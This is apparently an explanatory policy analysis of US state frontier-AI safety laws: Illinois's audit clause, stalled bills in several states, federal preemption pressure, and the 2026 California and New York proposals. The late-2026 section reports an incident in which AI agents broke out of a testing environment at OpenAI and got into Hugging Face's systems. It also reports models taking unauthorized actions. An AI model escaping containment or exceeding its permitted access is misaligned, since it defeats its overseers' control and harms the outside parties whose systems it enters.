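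S. 10373 would give New York more control over the auditors. From 2029, developers could use only auditors accredited by the state, and the state could bar an auditor's employees from taking jobs at a developer for a period afterwards. The center suggested a milder step for Illinois, which was to have the emergency management agency publish nonbinding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

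Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, made a separate objection that start-ups with few or no lawyers would have to spend scarce capital on compliance. But the audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Kudon replied that $500 million would become a modest sum as AI companies grew. Even so, a company with that much revenue can presumably afford the audit.

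### Why the clause survived in Illinois

The delay until 2028 probably made the clause easier to accept, but it can't be the main reason it survived. California's legislature deleted the audit requirement from SB 53 even though audits would have started more than four years after the bill passed. The Illinois requirement starts about 18 months after the governor's signature.

A willing governor is also a weaker explanation than it seems. Illinois's constitution allowed Pritzker to veto SB 315 or return it with recommended changes, and he signed it as passed. But legislators removed the audits from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before either bill reached a governor. They may have been trying to avoid a veto, but there is no direct evidence that Newsom or Hochul objected to those audit clauses.

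Company support seems more important. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, which made it harder for trade groups to argue that developers could not comply. Neither company had publicly endorsed SB 53 when California's spending committee deleted its audit requirement in August 2025, and Anthropic endorsed the bill ten days later. But the companies had their own reasons for supporting SB 315. OpenAI said it wanted a common national standard, and Anthropic had contributed to the amendments.

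The two earlier laws probably helped too. California already required large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and New York's similar rules were due to take effect in January 2027, so developers had little reason to fight those duties again in Illinois. This left more time for the audit clause, the main point of contention in committee. In California, legislators had bargained over audits at the same time as penalties, definitions, revenue thresholds and whistleblower rules.

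But opponents could also use the earlier laws against the audit. Kudon complained that it violated the principle of "three states all following the same framework" in the first year of frontier legislation. Hochul had used a similar argument to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Illinois legislators rejected this argument, perhaps because an extra audit doesn't prevent a company from using one safety framework in all three states.

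Legislative procedure may be an underrated explanation for what happened to the audit requirement in each state. California's spending committee decided on SB 53 in private and announced the requirement's deletion without giving reasons. LegiScan's record of Illinois's SB 315 shows no referral to a separate spending committee. Critics there raised their objections before committees whose members could ask for a better clause, as Curran did. Lobbyists surely met Illinois legislators in private as well, so the contrast is only partial.

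The clause also had committed supporters. Didech had wanted audits since at least March 2025. He told Capitol News Illinois that he had discussed the requirement with House legal staff, and that a working group of legislators had researched whether any companies could carry out the audits. The Secure AI Project, which had formally backed SB 53, supported the requirement in Illinois and suggested amendments.

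Legislators may also have taken the danger more seriously by then. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help build a biological weapon.

One successful bill can't show how much each of these factors mattered. Company support and the earlier laws best fit the difference between Illinois and California, since SB 53 had neither when it lost its audit requirement. But Illinois had both at once, so comparing the two states can't separate their effects.

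### Failed bills as a source of text

Parts of SB 315's audit clause closely resemble text from bills that failed. SB 1047 would have required the auditor to assess a developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance. SB 315 uses the same phrase, although nothing else in the Illinois act requires a company to designate such people. The Illinois sentence then refers to "such implementation" but hasn't mentioned any implementation. These mismatches suggest that someone adapted the clause from an older text without fully revising it to fit the new act.

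Both bills also require the lead auditor's signature and make the developer keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. Another requirement, that auditors draw on people with technical expertise in model safety, may have come from Didech's 2025 proposal. SB 1047's wording may have reached Illinois indirectly, through the early version of the RAISE Act, which also had an audit clause.

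Dropped provisions can therefore return in later bills, but legislators then have no enacted law to cite in their defense. Illinois legislators could cite California and New York for most of the rest of SB 315, but they had to defend audits on their merits.

The audit clause Illinois enacted is also much weaker than SB 1047's. California's auditors would have judged whether a company had taken reasonable care, under rules written by the state, and the attorney general could have read their full reports. Illinois auditors mostly check whether a company has kept its own promises, and the state receives a redacted copy of their report. The narrower version was easier to add to laws like SB 53 because it checks compliance with a duty developers already have. SB 1047's release ban and liability for damages would have created new duties, and neither appears in the three enacted laws.

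Gounardes's bill follows the same approach, adding verification to the framework that New York already requires. He introduced it on May 15, 2026, before either chamber in Illinois had voted on SB 315. Its list of what the auditor must assess is closer to Didech's failed 2025 proposal than to SB 315. Gounardes's and Didech's lists both start with compliance and unclear passages, and also cover improper redactions and misleading statements. Gounardes's drafters may have copied Didech's proposal, or both sets of drafters may have worked from the same unpublished draft.

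## Stalled bills, Colorado's delayed law and federal pressure

Illinois was one of at least six states whose legislators were working on frontier bills in early 2026. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, lists the others as Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Four of those five copied heavily from California's SB 53, which was already law. None of the five has passed a frontier law.

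| Bill | Sponsor | Main source text | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts S.2630 | Committee redraft of a bill by Barry Finegold, Democrat | SB 53 | Sent to the Senate's spending committee, October 2025 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Sarah Lightner, Republican | Early 2025 drafts from other states | In a House committee, March 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | Doug Fiefia, Republican | SB 53 and New York's final act | Filed with bills not passed, March 2026 |
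| Nebraska LB 1083 | Tanya Storer, Republican | SB 53 | Postponed indefinitely, April 2026 |
| Tennessee SB 2171 and HB 1898 | Ken Yager, Republican, in the Senate | SB 53 | House passed a narrowed version; Senate bill died, April 2026 |

### Massachusetts switches templates

Senator Finegold filed the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) in January 2025, less than four months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Much of its text came from SB 1047, including the release ban, the shutdown capability, the 72-hour incident reports and the yearly statement signed by a senior executive. The Massachusetts bill also kept the yearly outside audit but called the auditor a "third-party investigator."

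On October 8, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53, a joint committee filed a replacement bill under the same title. It kept the opening section, on a state fund for AI companies, but the regulatory part now used SB 53's name, definitions, penalties and ten framework subjects. CalCompute, California's planned computing cluster, appeared in the bill as "MassCompute."

Within one bill, legislators replaced text that a governor had vetoed with text that the same governor had just signed, which is unusually clear evidence of political precedent. The change doesn't show that they preferred SB 53's text on its merits, since they may simply have thought it would be easier to pass.

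The drafters seem to have copied California's SB 53 quickly, without checking that every clause still worked. The bill's first section uses "the general court," the formal name of the Massachusetts legislature, but the copied part keeps California's term, "the Legislature." SB 53 has a separate section on incident reporting, and a company that follows an approved federal reporting rule counts as complying with that section only. The Massachusetts Legislature's redraft puts the reporting rules in the same section as the rules on safety frameworks, so a company could argue that meeting a federal reporting rule also satisfies its framework duties. A judge would probably reject that argument.

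The committee approved the redraft on October 16 and sent it to Senate Ways and Means, which reviews spending. The Massachusetts Legislature's bill history had recorded no further action by March 2026. Nobody has publicly explained the delay. The budget may have been an obstacle, since the fund and the computing cluster would cost money, but this is a guess. The case shows that a near-copy of an enacted law can stall in a wealthy, Democratic state without any visible fight.

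### Michigan's audit bill

Representative Lightner introduced the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) on June 24, 2025, two weeks before Senator Wiener turned California's SB 53 into a transparency bill, so she cannot have copied the published text of that version. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, compared the Michigan bill with the RAISE Act and the July version of SB 53. All three required safety protocols, but only Michigan's required outside audits, and it was the only one that did not make developers report incidents to the state.

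A closer match is the proposal Daniel Didech made in Illinois that March. Lightner's bill had the same $100 million spending threshold, almost the same list of things for the auditor to check, and the same 90-day deadline for publishing the report. Lightner's drafters either copied Didech's text or worked from the same unpublished draft. The Secure AI Project may link the states, since its analyst Andrew Doris testified for Lightner's bill, according to MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, but his testimony doesn't show that the group helped write it.

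Michigan's drafters adapted the whistleblower rules to state law. A company that retaliated against an employee would have faced a fine of at most $500, a figure apparently taken from the state's existing whistleblower statute. The bill was tougher on imminent dangers and would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a developer's activities before harm occurred.

The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill unchanged on September 10, 2025. The next day it went to the Communications and Technology Committee, and a week later to Regulatory Reform, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025). LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) listed it as still in committee on March 19, 2026. Leaders sometimes move a bill to find it a friendlier committee and sometimes to bury it, and either motive could explain these moves.

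Michigan's legislature meets nearly all year, so a shortage of time can't explain why its bill stalled. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported that the bill had support from both parties but was likely to get stuck. Republicans control the House and Democrats control the Senate, which makes it difficult to pass any law. But this bill never left the House, so disagreement between the chambers could have mattered only indirectly, by making the effort look pointless.

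The bill also met some ideological opposition. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, argued in *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach* that the bill would drive AI development out of the state, probably to Asia. Federal pressure is unlikely to be why the bill first stalled, since that happened before President Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December.

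### Utah and the White House memo

Fiefia, a former Google employee, unveiled HB 286 the day before Utah's 2026 session opened. A House committee approved a substitute text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), which took its thresholds and safety-plan topics from SB 53. As in New York's final act, developers would have had to describe their practices "in detail," repeat violations could have cost $3 million, and academic research at universities was exempt.

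Utah's HB 286 was stricter than either law on stolen models. It would have required large developers to report any theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt, as SB 53's July 2025 text would have done. It would also have required a child protection plan from large developers whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users.

*As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that the committee's vote was unanimous. The House then "circled" the bill, meaning it set the bill aside without a vote.

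The White House made its opposition formal in a memo dated February 12. Apart from its heading, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is one sentence, which calls the bill "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda." The memo contains no legal objection or proposed amendment.

In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Fiefia blamed the memo for the bill's failure. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that the memo arrived days before Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to circle the bill. But FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House circled the bill on February 5, a week before the date on the memo.

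Private pressure may have started earlier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on February 15, reported that White House officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, and that one source said no change would satisfy them. It is unclear whether Snider knew about those conversations by February 5. Deseret News (2026) reported that some Utah policy experts were already worried in January about a clash with the administration.

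The memo more likely kept the House from returning to the bill. Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters afterwards that he understood the administration's concerns about states telling the federal government what to do on national security. His remark described HB 286 poorly, since the bill regulated companies and excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, but it showed that he sided with the administration. With about three weeks of the session left, House leaders could stop the bill by doing nothing. They also had a substitute in Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots, which Schultz promised to move forward. That bill had cleared the House by February 26.

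### Nebraska and Tennessee

Senator Storer's LB 1083 combined SB 53's main duties with child-safety rules for large chatbot providers. It also let the attorney general update the definitions of covered models and companies, a power that California's legislature kept for itself. Nobody testified against the bill at its hearing on February 9. Supporters included the attorney general's office, the Secure AI Project and two conservative religious groups, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026).

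The committee replaced the bill's entire text on March 24 with another senator's bill on chatbots that imitate human relationships, removing the frontier provisions. The legislature shelved the bill on April 17, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

Two outside groups had tried to influence the bill. White House officials had asked for changes in both Nebraska and Tennessee, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a second report published on April 9. CCIA (2026), the computer and communications trade association that had also opposed SB 53, wrote to Storer to oppose the bill six days before the replacement appeared.

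The replacement fits the White House explanation better. It would have barred minors from human-like chatbots and let users sue for up to $10,000 per incident, which a technology trade group is unlikely to have wanted. The administration objected to states regulating AI development but said it accepted laws protecting children. Still, Storer has not publicly explained the change, and the committee may have preferred a chatbot bill that no one had opposed at its own hearing.

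The best evidence of federal influence comes from Tennessee, where the bill's sponsor, Senator Yager, described it himself. He told a committee on April 7 that "this bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House," after a phone call that morning. He said the bill now covered only chatbots and did not regulate a company merely for being a frontier developer.

Accounts differ on how much of the Tennessee bill had survived. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) described it as still requiring frontier developers to publish plans on catastrophic risks. Yager sponsored the Senate bill and is probably the better authority on it, though the House version may have differed.

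The bill failed despite the concession. The House passed its version 94 to 0 on April 16, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), but the Senate had sent its own bill back to committee the day before. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate bill as dead on April 24. White House pressure therefore explains why the frontier provisions shrank, but not why the Senate failed to pass a bill the White House had already reviewed.

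### Colorado as a negative precedent

An enacted law can also discourage other states from copying it, an effect called **negative precedent**. Legislators may see companies sue over the law, its own state repeatedly postpone it, or the governor who signed it come to regret it. The usual example in AI policy is Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, which addressed discrimination, not catastrophic risk.

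Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024, though he stated reservations. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it until June 30, 2026. A federal lawsuit then challenged its constitutionality, the US Department of Justice joined the case, and a court paused enforcement, according to Engine. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 189, which repealed and replaced the law before it took effect.

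The new version takes effect in January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it. It relies on notices and disclosure but drops the duty of care, risk management programs and impact assessments that were central to the original.

Other states retreated from Colorado's approach, but the timing weakens the claim that Colorado's troubles caused the retreat. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in early 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March, five months before Colorado's first postponement. He could have known that the Colorado law was controversial, but not that it would collapse. The legislature's vote suggests that Colorado's approach still appealed to lawmakers. In 2026 Virginia enacted HB 797, which only orders a study of whether independent organizations could check AI systems against good-practice standards.

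Connecticut Senator James Maroney's first broad AI bill failed in the spring of 2024, as Colorado was enacting its own, and another failed in 2025. Governor Ned Lamont had opposed these efforts, according to LexBlog. In 2026 Maroney succeeded with SB 5, a narrower bill covering frontier developers, chatbots and AI in employment. Colorado's experience may have encouraged him to narrow it, but his two defeats and Lamont's skepticism would have too.

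Colorado's retreat did not deter New York's Senate. Engine reports that the Senate passed S 1169, a Colorado-style bill with independent audits of high-risk systems, and sent it to the Assembly in June 2026, weeks after Colorado had abandoned the model. However, passing one chamber is much easier than becoming law.

These cases are only loosely relevant to frontier safety. Colorado's original law affected employers, lenders and small software firms across the economy, so it had many potential opponents. California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties on perhaps five large companies, most of which already published safety plans. A frontier law is therefore less likely to meet such broad resistance.

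A long delay between signing and enforcement puts a law at risk in other states too. Opponents of Colorado's law had about two years to postpone, challenge and replace it before any company had to obey it. Illinois's audit requirement does not start until 2028, so its opponents also have time to attack it before it produces results. There is no sign yet that they have succeeded.

SB 53 has shown little sign of becoming a negative precedent. Legislators in at least four states were using its text within five months of its signing. Utah's bill might have become a different sort of negative precedent, by showing other Republicans that a frontier bill would anger the White House. But officials contacted Nebraska and Tennessee directly, so there is no way to tell whether Utah's experience also influenced legislators there.

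### Federal attempts to override state laws

Preemption lets a federal law override state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill and failed again, according to Engine.

In December 2025 President Trump turned to an executive order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told agencies to withhold some broadband funds from states with rules the administration considered onerous. The order named only Colorado's law, although a leaked draft had criticized SB 53. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that might displace state rules. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the authority to do this, and consider an act of Congress the most likely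 way to override frontier AI laws.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order worked mainly as a threat of lawsuits and lost funding. In March 2026, the White House followed it with recommendations to Congress that said states should not be allowed to regulate AI development. These had no legal force either, but opponents of state bills could cite them, as NetChoice did in Tennessee when it argued that the frontier provisions of Yager's bill were the kind of regulation the White House had ruled out.

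The most concrete proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released in June 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

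If Congress enacted the draft in June 2027, for example, its three-year override would last until June 2030 and would probably block Illinois's first audits. But Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced the draft.

### How the threat of preemption changes bills

Legislators could respond to this threat in ways that make frontier bills more common or rarer. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

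#### Haste

Wiener expanded SB 53 a week after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote. He may have been hurrying to pass a law before Congress acted, but it is at least as likely that he expanded the bill because the vote had removed a threat. In *The State of State AI Law*, Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that state legislators believed they had "a window" to shape AI policy, which is consistent with either motive.

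Passing a state law early gives it no legal protection from Congress, which can override existing state laws as easily as future ones. Any benefit would have to be political. For instance, Congress might hesitate to cancel rules that companies already follow, or might copy them into federal law.

The case for haste is weak and rests largely on timing. When supporters of frontier bills did call for speed, they mostly pointed to the technology. Doris told Michigan legislators that the window for getting ahead of dangerous AI behavior was closing quickly. Fiefia argued that Congress was too gridlocked to act, which is a reason for states to legislate but not to rush.

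#### Harmonized text

If every state passes the same law, opponents have less reason to complain about a patchwork. This reasoning may have influenced the RAISE Act, since Governor Hochul welcomed the final law's "unified benchmark" with California, but she may have cared more about avoiding a fight with the industry. Phillips-Robins and Singer argue that because the two laws are similar, developers have so far avoided the extra burden that supporters of preemption predicted. After Illinois acted, Davis Wright Tremaine described the three laws as a "de facto national compliance standard."

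The White House worked against the Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills even though all three resembled California's SB 53. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, had criticized SB 53 itself as part of the patchwork of state laws. Copying California may even have made matters worse for the administration, because each additional state would strengthen a national standard that California had written and Congress had not approved.

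#### Clauses accepting federal rules

A **federal-equivalence clause** lets a developer meet a state duty by following a comparable federal rule. SB 53's version, which the Massachusetts redraft copied, works as follows:

1. A state official finds a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, and formally approves it.
2. A developer tells the state that it will follow the federal standard.
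3. While it does so, it counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.
4. If the federal standard later becomes too weak, the state must withdraw its approval.

The Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills had similar provisions. The Michigan bill did not, perhaps because Lightner introduced it before SB 53's clause existed. This pattern suggests that most drafters copied the clause from SB 53 rather than inventing it separately in response to federal pressure.

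Supporters did use the clause to reassure people worried about conflict with Washington. Doris told a Tennessee advisory council that it was "a bridge to potential federal action." But it does little against preemption. The clause has no effect unless an equivalent federal rule exists, and a federal law that overrides state rules would do so whether or not a state had agreed to it. A weaker federal standard, which opponents of state laws would probably prefer, would not qualify for approval. In Utah, the White House called the bill unfixable despite the clause.

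#### Adding child safety

Sponsors also combined frontier duties with protections for children, which the December order seemed to exempt from preemption. Storer told her committee that LB 1083 complied with the order because states could still regulate AI as it relates to minors, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. Her statement is direct evidence that the order influenced how she defended her bill, though she may have included the child-safety rules without it. Chatbots' effects on teenagers were already a popular cause, and Fiefia told the House about a boy who had used a chatbot before his death.

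The law firm Mintz (2026) noted that the White House opposed Utah's bill despite the order's apparent exemption for child safety. In Nebraska, and in Tennessee by Yager's account, combining child safety with frontier AI duties gave legislators an easy way to retreat, because they could remove the frontier duties and still say they were protecting children.

#### Narrowing and abandonment

The effect of federal pressure is best documented where it made legislators drop frontier provisions. Yager's statement is direct evidence of this in Tennessee. In Utah, the memo and Speaker Schultz's response make it likely that the White House helped keep the bill from a vote, although the House had set it aside earlier. The effect is least certain in Nebraska.

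All three states have Republican legislatures, so the White House was pressing members of the president's own party. It had less influence over Democrats. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously two months after the White House told Congress that states should not regulate AI development. In December 2026, California legislators introduced bills that Newsweek noted could conflict with the Great American AI Act if Congress passed it.

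Not all Republicans gave in to federal pressure, either. Pennsylvania state senator Tracy Pennycuick told NPR she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing because it took too long. But her bill was about chatbots, the kind of AI law the White House was willing to leave to the states.

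## Whether a modest first law limits or enables stricter ones

On December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, lawmakers introduced bills that would go far beyond SB 53. New York legislators had proposed a similar expansion of the RAISE Act in late October. Supporters of strict AI rules have long had to decide whether to accept a weak law first, since it might become the most that any state will require of developers, or it might give later legislators something to build on.

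### The ceiling argument and the floor argument

The ceiling argument runs as follows.

1. A first law passes because the governor and the main companies can live with it, so its duties are modest.
2. Companies organize their compliance around it, and officials begin to treat it as the accepted standard.
3. Opponents of a stricter bill no longer have to argue against regulation as such. They can defend the existing law and warn that a different one would create a patchwork.
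4. Legislators who feel they have dealt with the problem have less reason to fight for more.
5. Sponsors therefore cut later bills to match the first law, or lose them.

If this is right, later laws would likely resemble the first in strictness as well as wording. Companies would likely endorse copies of the first law and resist additions, and the first state would likely leave its own law unchanged for years.

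The floor argument starts from the same modest law.

1. The law settles basic questions, such as what a frontier model is and which companies have duties.
2. It gives an agency the job of receiving reports, and the agency hires people who understand the subject.
3. Developers' reports show officials what the law misses.
4. Drafters can write a stricter rule as an amendment, so they have to win an argument only about the new part.
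5. Stricter duties therefore become cheaper to add and more likely to pass.

On this view, later bills should keep the first law's text and add new duties. Sponsors should cite evidence gathered under the first law, and the first state should revisit its statute fairly soon.

Those who see a modest first law as a floor for stricter ones compare it with having no law, while those who see it as a ceiling compare it with the stricter law that might have passed if legislators had waited. The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions, and nobody can observe what would have passed after a delay. Both could also be right about different clauses, since a penalty might be hard to raise in a state where a reporting duty is easy to extend.

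The laws enacted so far include one good example for each side. Governor Hochul cut back New York's stricter RAISE Act to match California's law and defended the result as a common benchmark, which supports the argument that a modest first law acts as a ceiling. Illinois legislators adopted the California and New York duties and added an audit to check compliance, which supports the argument that a modest first law acts as a floor. Neither example shows whether a state will toughen its own law, as legislators in California and New York proposed in late 2026.

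### The political window of late 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment at OpenAI and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer, told Newsweek that hundreds of agents had coordinated in the incident and that its scale had shocked even safety researchers. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) quotes Ben Snyder of Encode AI, one of the groups behind SB 53, as saying that every major frontier company had had incidents of models taking actions they weren't supposed to.

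Public alarm grew in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The person who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports left soon after. Snyder told StateScoop that a former Anthropic employee's viral thread had made the dangers of advanced AI "almost like a kitchen table discussion" for the first time.

Both governors responded within weeks. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the "kill switch," as Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. That month, Hochul also raised the idea of requiring a kill switch, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

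The political window had opened while both legislatures were out of session, much as it had after the 2024 veto. In Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, said that "Frontier AI is not waiting on the legislative calendar" and urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

This time California officials used the gap to prepare. Newsom's order produced recommendations by mid-November, and legislators had bills ready on the day the new session opened, while Kingdon's window was open. After the 2024 veto, the governor's experts took almost nine months to publish their final report.

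#### The November report

California's Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report, released on November 18, recommends that:

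- the state set minimum safety standards, instead of leaving them to the companies
- developers undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment
- developers prepare verified ways of shutting their models down, and the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- developers report more kinds of safety incidents
- the state be able to cap **recursive self-improvement**, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

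The recommendation on minimum standards is the sharpest break with SB 53, which lets each company set its own.

Newsom had already signed two other laws that set up part of the necessary system. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which would assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised the report but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verification organizations. Those decisions can matter a great deal. The Illinois audit law, for example, lets the developer select and pay its own auditor.

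Newsom asked Congress and President Trump to adopt the framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling," according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The decision to sign any resulting state bills will fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January and has promised to move quickly on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Becerra said that California had the first frontier AI safety law but not yet the strongest, which nearly restates Newsom's argument that the framework should be a floor.

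### New York's RAISE Act 2.0

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced S10731, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October. As StateScoop describes it, the bill would add several duties to the existing act:

- **Licensed examiners.** Independent examiners with a state license would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments.
- **Quarterly reports on automated research.** Developers would have to tell the state how much of their AI research is automated, and whether they use models to speed up the development of future ones.
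- **72-hour reports.** They would also have to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research.
- **Limits on computing power.** A state office called DIGIT (the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) could restrict the computing resources a developer uses for training and automated research, if this was necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.
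- **Court orders.** The attorney general could ask a judge to halt dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York.

Some of this restores what Hochul's rewrite removed, including the attorney general's power to seek injunctions. The bill also replaces the revenue test with a return to a spending test, which covers companies that spend more than $1 billion on frontier development over three years. It would therefore cover a well-funded company that has not yet released a product.

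The 72-hour deadline comes from the existing act, though the events a company would have to report are new. The licensed examiners resemble the accredited auditors in S. 10373, the bill Gounardes had introduced in May. The power over computing resources has no counterpart in the original RAISE Act, SB 53 or the Illinois law.

Snyder considered the examiners one of the most important provisions. He said outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident had only limited access to company information and a few days to work. State-licensed examiners with the same technical background as company staff would be harder to mislead, though New York would have to find enough of them.

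The bill had almost no chance of passing in 2026 because the legislature's regular session was over. The two-year term ends in December, so the sponsors will have to file the bill again in January. Introducing it in October mainly served to publish a text while people were paying attention. According to Wilson (2026), Hochul has said that AI regulation will be a key topic of her State of the State address, but that does not commit her to this bill.

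### California's December bills

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI-related bills on December 7, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that committees have not yet heard the bills and that the session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027.

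#### AB 1

AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would amend SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. The table compares the two, drawing on Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Newsweek's account, and *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section reading by a supporter of the bill.

| Subject | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
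|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developer must publish and follow one | Kept |
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research and development |
| Recursive self-improvement | No specific rule | Counts as a catastrophic risk |
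| Outside checks | Developer discloses any use of outside evaluators | State assigns evaluators who work inside large developers |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | One hour |
| Loss of control over a model | Reportable only if someone dies or is hurt | Covers incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Emergency powers | None | Office of Emergency Services can order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release |

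AB 1 keeps much of SB 53's structure. Developers would still publish a safety framework, the Office of Emergency Services would still receive incident reports, and large developers would still have heavier duties than small ones. Bauer-Kahan did not have to argue again that a state may regulate catastrophic risk from frontier models.

The largest addition is the embedded evaluator, whom the state would assign to work inside the company. In Illinois, by contrast, developers choose and pay their yearly auditors. A developer would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. The assessment before internal use matters for self-improvement because a company could use a model to build its successor without ever selling it to the public.

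Several of the additions revive ideas from earlier bills. The state's power to suspend a model goes further than SB 1047's shutdown requirement, the $100 million spending test resembles the one in New York's June 2025 text, and the wider reporting rule moves back toward SB 53's July 2025 text.

#### SB 27

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, draws much less on SB 53 and is meant to slow AI development directly. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the bill's two main mechanisms, which would start on April 1, 2027. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but also criticize it in detail.

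The first mechanism caps the share of computing power that a company can devote to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. If legislators chose 50 percent, a company that now uses 70 percent for research would have to move the excess to other work, such as serving customers. Because the cap is a share, the company could still expand its research by expanding its total computing power.

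The other is a waiting period. For some time after last changing a model's weights, a developer could not use the model to automate AI research, but could still train and evaluate it, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security. The length of the wait is also left blank. If it were 90 days, a model finished on June 1 could not help build its successor until August 30.

Both mechanisms would apply to "very large" developers, defined as those that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. These companies would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of development in other ways or require that a minimum share of computing power go to safety.

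SB 27's penalties would be far larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. A court could impose $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever was greater, for each violation and each day. If legislators set the percentage at 1%, a company with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $200 million a day for each violation.

Lifland and colleagues identify several weaknesses in the bill. The most serious is that it exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so a company could use efficient smaller models for its research and avoid the waiting period. Start-ups could do research with a large developer's newest models and pass on the results. Companies could also choose how to measure their own computing power, and independent verification of their reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

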